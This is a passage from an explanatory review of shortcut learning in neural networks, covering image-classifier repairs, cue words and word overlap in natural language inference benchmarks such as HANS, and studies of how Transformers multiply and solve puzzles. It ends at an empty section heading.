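The last row shows that poor worst-group accuracy isn't enough to establish that a network learned the shortcut. A network trained only on grey backgrounds had no opportunity to learn it, yet did about as badly on the ordinary test pictures as the network trained on the skewed data. It had never seen scenery before, which may have been enough to cause its errors.

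These networks began with weights trained on ImageNet, so they may have had useful bird features before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore tested small networks without this pretraining, using the same kind of joined images as Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit at the top and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every image in at least one mismatched group. Yet a new classifier fitted to their features accurately identified the lower picture when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, though it did less well with cars and trucks. When the top digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, a new classifier identified even the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on those pictures alone.

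These results suggest that a network's decision rule may follow a shortcut almost completely while its earlier layers still extract the intended feature. The shortcut seems to replace the intended feature completely only in extreme cases, when the shortcut is perfect and the intended feature is much harder to learn. The "starvation" of one feature by another that Pezeshki and colleagues describe may therefore often weaken a feature without preventing the network from learning it. Likewise, a failed o.o.d. test does not show that the network lacks the intended feature.

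The last layer accounts for less of the preference for texture over shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on stylised pictures, which raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Geirhos and colleagues had raised shape bias to 81% by training the whole network on stylised pictures, so refitting the last layer achieved only about a fifth of that increase.

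### How separate the features are

Refitting the last layer can remove a shortcut completely only if the earlier layers have separated it from the intended feature. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) examines this with a "neuron spurious score", which measures how much a neuron depends on the shortcut feature, in convolutional networks and vision Transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them through attention. The shortcut features were partly separate from the others, more so in some architectures than in others. Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy but hardly changed the average spurious score, so the refitted networks were apparently still using the shortcut features, but in a way that caused fewer errors.

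*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) identifies one cause of this mixing in convolutional networks. In experiments with pictures of objects paired with misleading digits, individual filters often responded to the object at some positions and to the digit at others. Before the last layer, the network averages each filter's responses over the whole picture into a single number, so any weight the last layer puts on that number applies to both the object and the digit. On a scale where 100% means the output depends only on the object, the network scored 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after refitting.

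*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* finds that shortcut learning is spread throughout the network, with shallow layers mostly adding information about the shortcut and deep layers mostly losing information about the intended feature. A new last layer cannot recover what the deep layers have lost. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining could improve worst-group accuracy on medical images, but the networks remained susceptible to the shortcut.

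### Repair without a known shortcut

Most of these repairs require somebody to know the shortcut and label the groups, though Puli and colleagues' uniform-margin losses are an exception. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose its settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below their figure for ordinary training. The method still reached 86.9% with only 119 labelled pictures in the validation set, and 76.0% with about 60.

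Group DRO can also help when the group labels are somewhat wrong. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still had a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. Lipstick is a close substitute for gender in these photographs, so the experiment is little evidence of what happens when nobody has guessed the shortcut.

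*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared repairs under much harsher conditions. Most of its tests used only 800 training and 200 validation images, with a shortcut that matched the label 98% of the time in at least one class. Each of the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. The table shows average accuracy over the four groups for the dataset versions with a shortcut in both classes, and for an unmodified set of ovarian follicle images.

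| Task and shortcut | No repair | Last layer refitted | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
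| Follicle maturity; follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

RR-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the shortcut, and penalises the network for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the edited picture belongs to the new class. If the edit changed only the watermark, for example, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label.

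CFKD came first in six of the nine tests, but the comparison favours it. Its teacher, which in practice would be a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. Refitting the last layer was at a disadvantage because, to keep the data the same for every method, Delzer and Bender used pictures from the original training set, usually only 32 of them. The networks had often memorised these pictures already, which left few errors to learn from. The weak results from refitting therefore do not show that the networks had failed to learn the intended features.

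When a group has only two validation pictures, the network's accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the choice of settings depends largely on luck. For instance, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% on the squares with correct group labels but 86.8% with imperfect labels produced by software. The software groups pictures by what influenced the network's decisions, an approach that Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced. It produced no usable labels in four of the nine tests, and some of its successes required extensive tuning by researchers who already knew what the shortcut was.

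Retraining is harder when there are several shortcuts. Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups, so five attributes and two hair colours produced 64 groups in the lipstick experiment. The smallest group also limits the size of a balanced set. Removing one shortcut may leave others in place. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced an ImageNet classifier's reliance on backgrounds by refitting its last layer, but the classifier improved only slightly on a test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, where the background is not the main change.

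Waterbirds may also be getting too easy. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped it from an evaluation because the three pretrained models, including DINOv2 and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the background correlation. The study was not designed to find out why, so it is unclear whether such models are less prone to shortcuts in general or just very good at recognising birds.

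## Cue words and word overlap in language inference

People who write examples for language datasets can introduce shortcuts by accident, whereas the researchers who made Waterbirds did so deliberately. The best-studied case is *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and chooses one of three labels: "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither.

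Researchers built the two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, by showing each premise to a paid online worker, who wrote one hypothesis for each label. The SNLI instructions gave the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it.

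### Guessing the label from half the input

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis, without the premise, should not be able to do much better than guess. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only their words and pairs of adjacent words. It correctly labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always choosing the most common label would give about 35%.

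They call the patterns behind this result *annotation artefacts*, and trace many of them to habits that helped the workers write quickly. To contradict a premise, workers often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". To write a hypothesis that followed from the premise, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the example from the instructions. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, with added details and reasons. In SNLI, even "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises describe pictures of dogs.

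Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The artefacts pass the data check, but the split is weaker evidence about the models. A model that had learned only the classifier's rule would get every hard pair wrong. These models got most of them right, so they must also have used the premise. The hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons.

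Deleting the easy pairs would not fix the dataset. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a cue for the other two classes. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers instead had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model. Models that see only the hypothesis do poorly on the resulting dataset, ANLI.

### Three rules based on word overlap

Other cues involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposed three rules that a model might learn from MultiNLI:

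- **Lexical overlap:** answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.
- **Subsequence:** answer "entailment" if the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words.
- **Constituent:** answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

These rules usually work. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning a second cue, without giving up the overlap rule.

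McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out whether models had learned the rules. They wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose the words so that the hypotheses were plausible on their own. A model that follows the rules should answer "entailment" every time, scoring close to 100% on the half of HANS where the rules are right and close to 0% on the other half.

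They tested BERT, a Transformer that was then among the best language models, after fine-tuning it on MultiNLI. It scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. The table gives its accuracy on HANS and, for each rule, an example of a pair that the rule gets wrong.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
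| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT always treated "The doctor saw the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer saw the doctor". People found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their errors did not follow the shortcut rules. Online workers were right 75% of the time when the answer was "entailment" and 77% when it wasn't, and three trained linguists averaged 97%.

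HANS is an incomplete test of the shortcut because every pair in it has complete word overlap, so the correct answer varies while the cue stays the same. A model that answered "entailment" to any unfamiliar kind of sentence would score much the same as one that relied on word overlap. The swap check requires changing the overlap while keeping the correct answer the same.

### Adding the exceptions to the training data

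McCoy and colleagues carried out the retraining check by adding 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy did not fall. The architecture had evidently been capable of the right answers. They also point to earlier evidence that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects before this fine-tuning. The information seems to have been present without determining the answer, as with the last layers of the image classifiers.

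BERT might have memorised the templates, so the experiment was repeated with some of them left out of training. On the withheld pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. But when training excluded passive sentences where "entailment" is correct and included those where it isn't, accuracy on the excluded sentences fell from 100% to 0%. BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "no entailment", a new shortcut created by the training meant to fix the original one.

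Results were also mixed on an outside test of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. On pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Arguments with the cue words balanced

In Geirhos and colleagues' list of examples, the language model that relied on the word "not" was also BERT. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, gave it a claim, a reason and two statements called *warrants*, and tested whether it could pick the warrant that connects the reason to the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The alternative, that they all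 do, would support the opposite claim.

BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% that people without training achieve. But the warrants contain cues, such as the word "not". In 64% of questions across the dataset, only one of the two warrants includes "not", and choosing that one is right 61% of the time. When Niven and Kao gave BERT the warrants alone, with no argument to understand, its best run still reached 71%. "Not" cannot be the whole explanation, because in the test questions the warrant containing it was right only 52% of the time. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including common words such as "is", "do" and "are".

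To balance these cues, they added a second version of every question with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. A rule based only on the warrants gives the same answer both times, so it is right on exactly one of the two questions. On the balanced test, BERT averaged 50.4% and its best run scored 53.3%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The result supports this for the training they gave it, although the shortcut explains less here than for HANS. It explains BERT's high score on the original test, but not why BERT failed to learn the intended task, which requires knowledge about things like monopolies and search engines and came with only 1,210 training questions. Training on balanced questions raised accuracy above chance, but Niven and Kao attribute the improvement to further cues in the combinations of claims and warrants.

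### Newer models on the same kinds of test

Those results are now mainly of historical interest. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested models by prompting them, without any fine-tuning on the task. GPT-4 was right on 100% of the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, 73.5% of those where the subsequence rule does and 80.0% of those where the constituent rule does. Asking it to reason step by step raised the constituent score to 94.0% but lowered the subsequence score to 61.3%.

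Some weaker models of that period still behaved like BERT. Given three solved examples, LLaMA2-Chat-70B correctly labelled fewer than 4% of the misleading pairs of each kind and more than 99% of the others.

Yuan and colleagues also added irrelevant truths such as "and green is not red" to the end of hypotheses, which leaves the correct label unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The model may have treated "not" as a cue, but the added text may have lowered its accuracy in other ways. In a separate test, repeated phrases such as "red is red", which contain no negation, lowered its accuracy to 67.4%.

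More recent evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who removed every noun from both sentences and asked eight language models to label what was left. They report how much of its above-chance performance each model kept:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is one third, so a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 73% has kept about 70% of its margin above chance. The table shows six of the eight models, with ANLI figures averaged over the dataset's three rounds.

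| Model | Share kept on MultiNLI | Share kept on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |

Memorisation seems unlikely to explain the high scores on MultiNLI, even though the dataset is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public pre-training data from the OLMo project and found only 21% of MultiNLI's premises, compared with 72% of those from ANLI's first round. The models also did no better on pairs whose premises appeared in the data.

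The researchers also built 368 new pairs, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on new pairs written in MultiNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its usual cues. Removing the function words, which carry many of those cues, reversed this pattern.

The cues therefore still affect current models, but this does not show that the models rely on them when the sentences are complete. Once the nouns are removed, a cue word may be the best evidence left, so guessing from it is sensible. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much of its performance on ANLI as on MultiNLI, but this is one model, tested on only 400 pairs per task.

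### Sentence templates and subject areas

Newer research has looked for cues in the grammatical structure of questions. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. If most training questions about geography share one template, a model might learn to connect that template with geography and pay less attention to the words. Their opening example is a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same template.

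To test the idea, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each subject area had its own template. They then changed the wording or used a template from another area. These are the accuracies for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Wording | Usual template for the area | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
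| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model evidently learned to use some feature of the sentence's form, because replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference. But the cue cannot be the parts of speech alone, since replacing words with random ones of the same part of speech reduced accuracy to 13%.

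It is also debatable whether this was a shortcut. Shaib and colleagues wrote every template as a vague statement that one thing is related to another, to avoid revealing the subject area. Apart from the name in the question, only the template indicated which fact the model should supply, so using it was a reasonable way to do the task. A prompt that combines a place name with the template for musical genres has no obvious right answer.

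Shaib and colleagues found similar gaps in models they had not fine-tuned. When they replaced words with synonyms in prompts for judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% on the templates they counted as familiar and 36% on the others. However, they could not see which templates the model had trained on, so they counted a template as familiar for an example if the model had already answered that example correctly with it. A prompt that worked once is likely to work again after a small rewording, whatever the model has learned, so this definition produces part of the gap, much as in the circularity objection. They call their GPT-4o results speculative because they cannot confirm what the model trained on, and they did not test reasoning models.

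### Proposing cues and testing them with edits

In all of these studies, people had to think of the cue first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this step and then test whether a model uses each cue:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. The system merges duplicates and keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
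3. It checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label.
5. The pattern counts as verified if these edits reliably lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points.

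The second step is the data check, and the last two steps are a swap check. For MultiNLI, the system reduced 625 proposals to ten cues. Three of the cues measure word overlap and predict "entailment", six involve words such as "no" and "never" and predict "contradiction", and the last is a hypothesis much longer than its premise, which predicts "neutral". The edits verified nine of the ten cues for BERT. Reducing the word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points on average, which is the evidence that HANS could not provide.

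A human reviewer judged that 5 of 50 language inference edits had changed the meaning, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the correct labels changed, even a model with no shortcut could show an average fall of up to ten points, so the smaller effects are uncertain. An edit may also remove several cues at once, and the measured effect then cannot be attributed to any one of them.

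The cue that failed verification had the strongest correlation of all. It pairs "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as a sign that a model can ignore a highly predictive cue. But removing the cue lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.9 points from removing a negation in the hypothesis, which was a verified cue. With only 27 usable examples, the test was probably too small to detect the effect.

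A comparison with film reviews is more convincing. Words such as "terrible" predict a negative review, but they express the opinion that the classifier should detect. When edits removed these words but preserved the opinion, BERT's answers hardly changed, and the system verified none of the 13 cues it tested.

### What stronger pre-training changed

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same tests on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more extensive pre-training. Both models were fine-tuned on the same data, so the comparison gives some idea of what better pre-training can fix. The figures are averages of three training runs, and BERT's scores on HANS vary considerably between runs.

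| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| HANS pairs where the subsequence rule misleads | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| HANS pairs where the constituent rule misleads | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| Verified MultiNLI cues, out of ten | 9 | 6 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 59.0% | 55.7% |

RoBERTa was much better than BERT at distinguishing who did what to whom. It also seemed unaffected by three of the rarer contradiction cues that BERT used. But the edits show that it still relied on all three measures of word overlap, on negation in the hypothesis and on the hypothesis's length. Overlap apparently still made RoBERTa more likely to predict "entailment", but the grammar of the sentence could now outweigh it.

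RoBERTa's stronger pre-training did not help with the demographic shortcut in CivilComments. Its worst-group accuracy was three points lower than BERT's, a gap too small to show that stronger pre-training made the problem worse. Availability may explain the difference between the tasks. Pre-training on more text plausibly makes grammar easier for a model to extract, so the model can learn more from the few MultiNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rules. Either model can easily extract the name of a religion, which remains just as predictive of the labels.

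The repairs showed a similar difference, working better on CivilComments than on HANS. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used their automatically discovered cues to form groups and refitted the last layer. This raised worst-group accuracy to about 72% for both models, slightly better than Kirichenko and colleagues' result with groups labelled by people. On HANS, the best repair raised BERT's overall accuracy only from 52.4% to 65.0%, whereas McCoy and colleagues had reached nearly 100% by adding new examples. Only 72 of MultiNLI's more than 390,000 training pairs contradict the subsequence rule, and giving those pairs more weight cannot supply the kinds of sentence that are missing.

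## Multiplication, logic puzzles and path matching in Transformers

In the language tasks, a model could often pick the right label from a word or two. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that Transformers also take a shortcut when multiplying large numbers, even though the middle digits of the product depend on nearly every digit of both numbers. On their account, a model solves a multi-step problem by recalling pieces of similar calculations from its training data and joining them, without having learned the procedure.

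They call this *linearised path matching*, or linearised subgraph matching, and cite Geirhos and colleagues' article on shortcut learning when they introduce it. Path matching should give quick, correct answers when the training data contain similar patterns, and fail on problems that are unusual or more complex.

Dziri and colleagues propose another explanation, *error accumulation*. Larger problems take more steps, and a mistake in an early step usually spoils everything that depends on it, so the chance of a wrong answer grows with the size of the problem. This would happen even to a model that had learned the correct procedure. Path matching and error accumulation both predict failure on large problems, so low scores alone are not enough to tell which is responsible.

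### Drawing a calculation as a graph

Dziri and colleagues draw each calculation as a *computation graph* to compare a model's steps with those in its training data. The nodes are the inputs, the intermediate results and the answer, and an arrow runs from each number to every number computed from it. Their example graph, for 7 × 49, has 14 nodes.

| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
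| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | the digits of the two numbers |
| 1 | 28, 63 | 7 × 4 and 7 × 9 |
| 2 | 2, 8, 6, 3 | the tens and units of 28 and 63 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 + 6 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | the tens and units of 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 + 1 |
| 6 | 343 | the digits 3, 4 and 3 joined together |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. The graph's *reasoning depth* is its highest layer number, here 6, and measures how many steps must be done in sequence.

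*Reasoning width* is meant to measure how many values a solver has to track at once. Dziri and colleagues take each node's shortest distance from an input and find the most common distance, which is 2 in this graph. Read literally, their definition makes the width 2, but the quantity they describe is the number of nodes at that distance, which is 4. They also use average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth, which is 14/6, or about 2.3.

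A language model generates text in one direction, so a graph must be linearised, or turned into a sequence, before a model can learn from it. The numbers can appear in any order, as long as each comes after the numbers it depends on. The resulting text is a *scratchpad*, a chain of thought in a fixed format that spells out every product and carry.

### Three tasks with exact procedures

Besides multiplication, Dziri and colleagues chose two other tasks. One is a logic puzzle about a row of houses, often called Einstein's puzzle. The solver uses clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" to work out each resident's name, favourite sport, car and so on. The computation graph follows a simple method of filling in, at each step, whichever cell of the solution table requires the fewest clues.

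In the other task, the solver receives a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5 and has to choose the numbers with the highest total, without choosing any two that are next to each other. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5. The standard method, called dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of the list. At each position i, it finds the best total available from there onwards:

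best(i) = max( best(i+1), number(i) + best(i+2), 0 )

The first option skips the current number, and the second takes it and skips its neighbour. In the example, the best totals from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. A second pass, from left to right, then finds the numbers that add up to 8.

Each task has an exact procedure that works for problems of any size. Transformers can in principle carry out all three procedures, as Dziri and colleagues note, so a failure would reflect what the model learned in training rather than a strict limit of the architecture.

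### Accuracy within and beyond the trained sizes

When Dziri and colleagues simply asked for the product of two three-digit numbers, GPT-4 was right 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. In a plain-language account also titled *Faith and fate* (2023), Dziri adds that GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4% for two four-digit numbers. Showing GPT-4 a few worked examples with scratchpads raised its accuracy on three-digit numbers to 92%, but accuracy on the largest problems remained near zero. GPT-4 solved every logic puzzle with two houses and two attributes, 10% of those with four of each and none with five of each, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). These figures are for models from early 2023, and newer models multiply far better.

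The models might have failed because they had seen too few examples. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on almost every problem up to a certain size, except for the logic puzzles, which had too many possible versions to cover.

| Task | Training examples | Largest sizes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | about 1.8 million | 3 × 3 digits and 4 × 2 digits |
| Choosing numbers from a list | about 142,000 | 5 numbers |
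| Logic puzzles | about 41,000 | 4 houses, 4 attributes |

(An appendix to the paper swaps the last two counts. But there are 177,155 possible lists of up to five numbers, and 80% of that is about 142,000, which matches the share used for training.)

GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. For instance, it had trained on 3 × 3-digit and 4 × 2-digit products, but Quanta Magazine reports that it got only 2% of 4 × 3-digit products right.

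Training on scratchpads did not solve the problem. For multiplication, it covered only products up to 3 × 2 digits, because a worked example takes about 250 tokens, compared with about 20 for a question and answer alone. Gallagher (2024), in a commentary also titled *Faith and Fate*, reads the accuracy as between 92% and 100% within those sizes and much worse beyond them. The pattern was the same for the other tasks and when the researchers limited the depth or width of the training graphs instead of the size of the problems.

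Networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, a phenomenon called *grokking*. To see whether this would happen with multiplication, Dziri and colleagues trained one model for 420,000 steps without scratchpads, which cost $50,000, and another for 30,000 steps with them, which cost $40,000. Neither improved on larger problems. Adding the missing sizes to the training data was impractical, since training on every product up to 5 × 5 digits would have cost an estimated $12 million without scratchpads and $700 million with them.

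One further experiment fits the shortcut explanation less well. GPT-3 splits numbers into chunks of several digits, which might make arithmetic harder. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, from scratch with one token per digit, on about 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits. It could not multiply even new pairs of three-digit numbers, which were well within its training range. Because the model failed even this i.i.d. test, its failure needs an explanation other than a shortcut.

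### Digits that do not need the full procedure

Models often got part of a wrong answer right, especially the first and last digits. Dziri and colleagues use *relative information gain* to predict which parts of an answer a model could get without going through the whole calculation:

relative information gain = ( H(Y) − H(Y | X) ) / H(Y)

Here Y is one digit of the answer and X is one or more digits of the question. H(Y), the entropy of Y, measures how uncertain Y is, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. The gain is 0 if X gives no information about Y and 1 if X determines Y.

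For example, the last digit of a product has an entropy of 3.03 bits over all combinations of the two numbers' last digits. If one number ends in 5, the product must end in 0 or 5, but if that number ends in 7, all ten endings are equally likely. On average, knowing how one number ends leaves 2.36 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is (3.03 − 2.36) / 3.03, or about 0.22. Knowing how both numbers end gives a gain of 1.

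This follows from place value. If the numbers are 10a + b and 10c + d, where b and d are their last digits, their product is 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd. Every term except bd is a multiple of 10, so the product has the same last digit as bd. For example, 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56. The table gives the gain for several digits of the product of two three-digit numbers.

| Known digits | Digit of the product | Relative information gain |
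|---|---|---|
| Last digit of each number | last | 1.00 |
| First digit of each number | first | 0.79 |
| Last digit of each number | second to last | 0.10 |
| First digit of each number | second | 0.09 |

As the measure predicts, models got the first and last digits right much more often than the whole product. They were also good at predicting the number of trailing zeros and the rough size of the answer. In the list task, the first three numbers nearly determine whether the first one belongs in the answer (a gain of 0.97), and models were most accurate on that choice.

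The last-digit rule is a doubtful example of a shortcut. It works for numbers of any length and is also the first step of long multiplication. A model that followed the full procedure but made occasional mistakes would also do well on the last digit, since that digit takes only one multiplication and no carrying.

The first digit is somewhat better evidence of a shortcut, because long multiplication produces it last, after all the carries. But slips in the lower places rarely change the first digit, so someone using the correct procedure carelessly could show the same pattern. Dziri sees nothing wrong with shortcuts themselves, since people also use them to answer quickly. But Dziri thinks people can tell when a shortcut applies, a skill language models seem to lack.

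### Counting familiar pieces

The main evidence for path matching comes from comparing the steps that a fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote with the steps in its training data. The comparison works as follows:

1. Turn the model's written steps into a computation graph.
2. For each node, take its *full computation*, which is the node together with everything it depends on.
3. Count how often the same piece appears in the graphs of the training problems.
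4. Average these counts at each depth, separately for problems with correct and incorrect final answers.

In 7 × 49, for example, the full computation of 14 consists of 7, 4, 9, 28, 63, 8, 6 and 14 itself. The same computation appears in 7 × 249, so a model trained on 7 × 249 could reuse it through path matching.

In both multiplication and the list task, the pieces of correctly answered problems appeared significantly more often in the training data than the pieces of incorrectly answered ones. The counts approached zero for the deepest pieces in both groups, because no test problem was in the training set. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the correct answers may come from pattern matching rather than general reasoning.

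The comparison shows only a correlation, and frequent pieces may be easier for other reasons. A piece that involves few digits appears in many problems and is also easier to calculate by any method. Separating the counts by depth partly controls for this, but two pieces of the same depth can still differ in size.

A more serious problem is that the counts use the model's own steps. The training graphs contain no mistakes, so a wrong step will almost never match one of them. Suppose a model follows the correct procedure but writes 7 × 9 = 62. Neither that step nor anything the model builds on it occurs in the training data, so the problem gets a low count, and the final answer will probably be wrong too. Low counts would therefore correlate with wrong answers even if the model never matched stored pieces. Counting the pieces of each problem's correct solution would avoid this.

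Dziri and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no access to the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally, so they could not check which parts of the preceding text a model used to write each step.

### Removing examples from the training data

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, called the subgraph counts "indirect evidence" and tested the idea by changing the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to add two numbers between 0 and 99. When trained on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then trained a new model on every sum except the 441 in which both numbers are between 40 and 60. Although it was trained on more than 95% of the sums, this model got the omitted ones right only near the edges of the missing block and failed towards the middle.

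Leaving out a smaller block, with a side of 10 instead of 20, did not hurt performance, presumably because every sum in it was close to one the model had seen. The failures also appeared in much larger models, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. A model that had learned to add should not need to have seen neighbouring sums, so these experiments support the view that the models relied on similar cases. The experiments resemble the retraining check, except that Hu and colleagues removed helpful examples instead of a misleading cue.

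When the model wrote out its steps, it could now solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. The first sum requires 4 + 4 in the tens column, a step the model had seen in the units column. The second requires 4 + 4 + 1, which no training example contained. In general, the model succeeded when every step had appeared in training and failed otherwise, as path matching predicts.

However, the pieces in this experiment are very small. Column addition has only 200 steps, two for each pair of digits (with and without a carry), and schoolchildren memorise most of them. A model that had stored all 200 and applied them in the right order would be using the intended procedure. Hu and colleagues classify a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can cover. The model with written steps arguably meets that standard, despite its missing entries. Whether a model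 counts as matching pieces or following a procedure therefore depends partly on how large the pieces are.

Gallagher makes a related complaint that Dziri and colleagues never specify what kind of approximate matching they mean. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) later offered a formal definition. Gallagher also asks why addition was so easy to fix if path matching is a general limitation of Transformers. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which researchers added information about each digit's position to the input. A model trained on 20-digit numbers could then add 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the extra information.

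This suggests that some models fail on long sums because they lose track of which digits belong together. In the terms used for image classifiers, digit position was not available enough, and making it easier to extract let the model learn a rule that worked on longer sums. According to Gallagher, the same change did not improve multiplication as much, so losing track of digit positions cannot be the whole explanation there.

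### Faulty steps and correct answers

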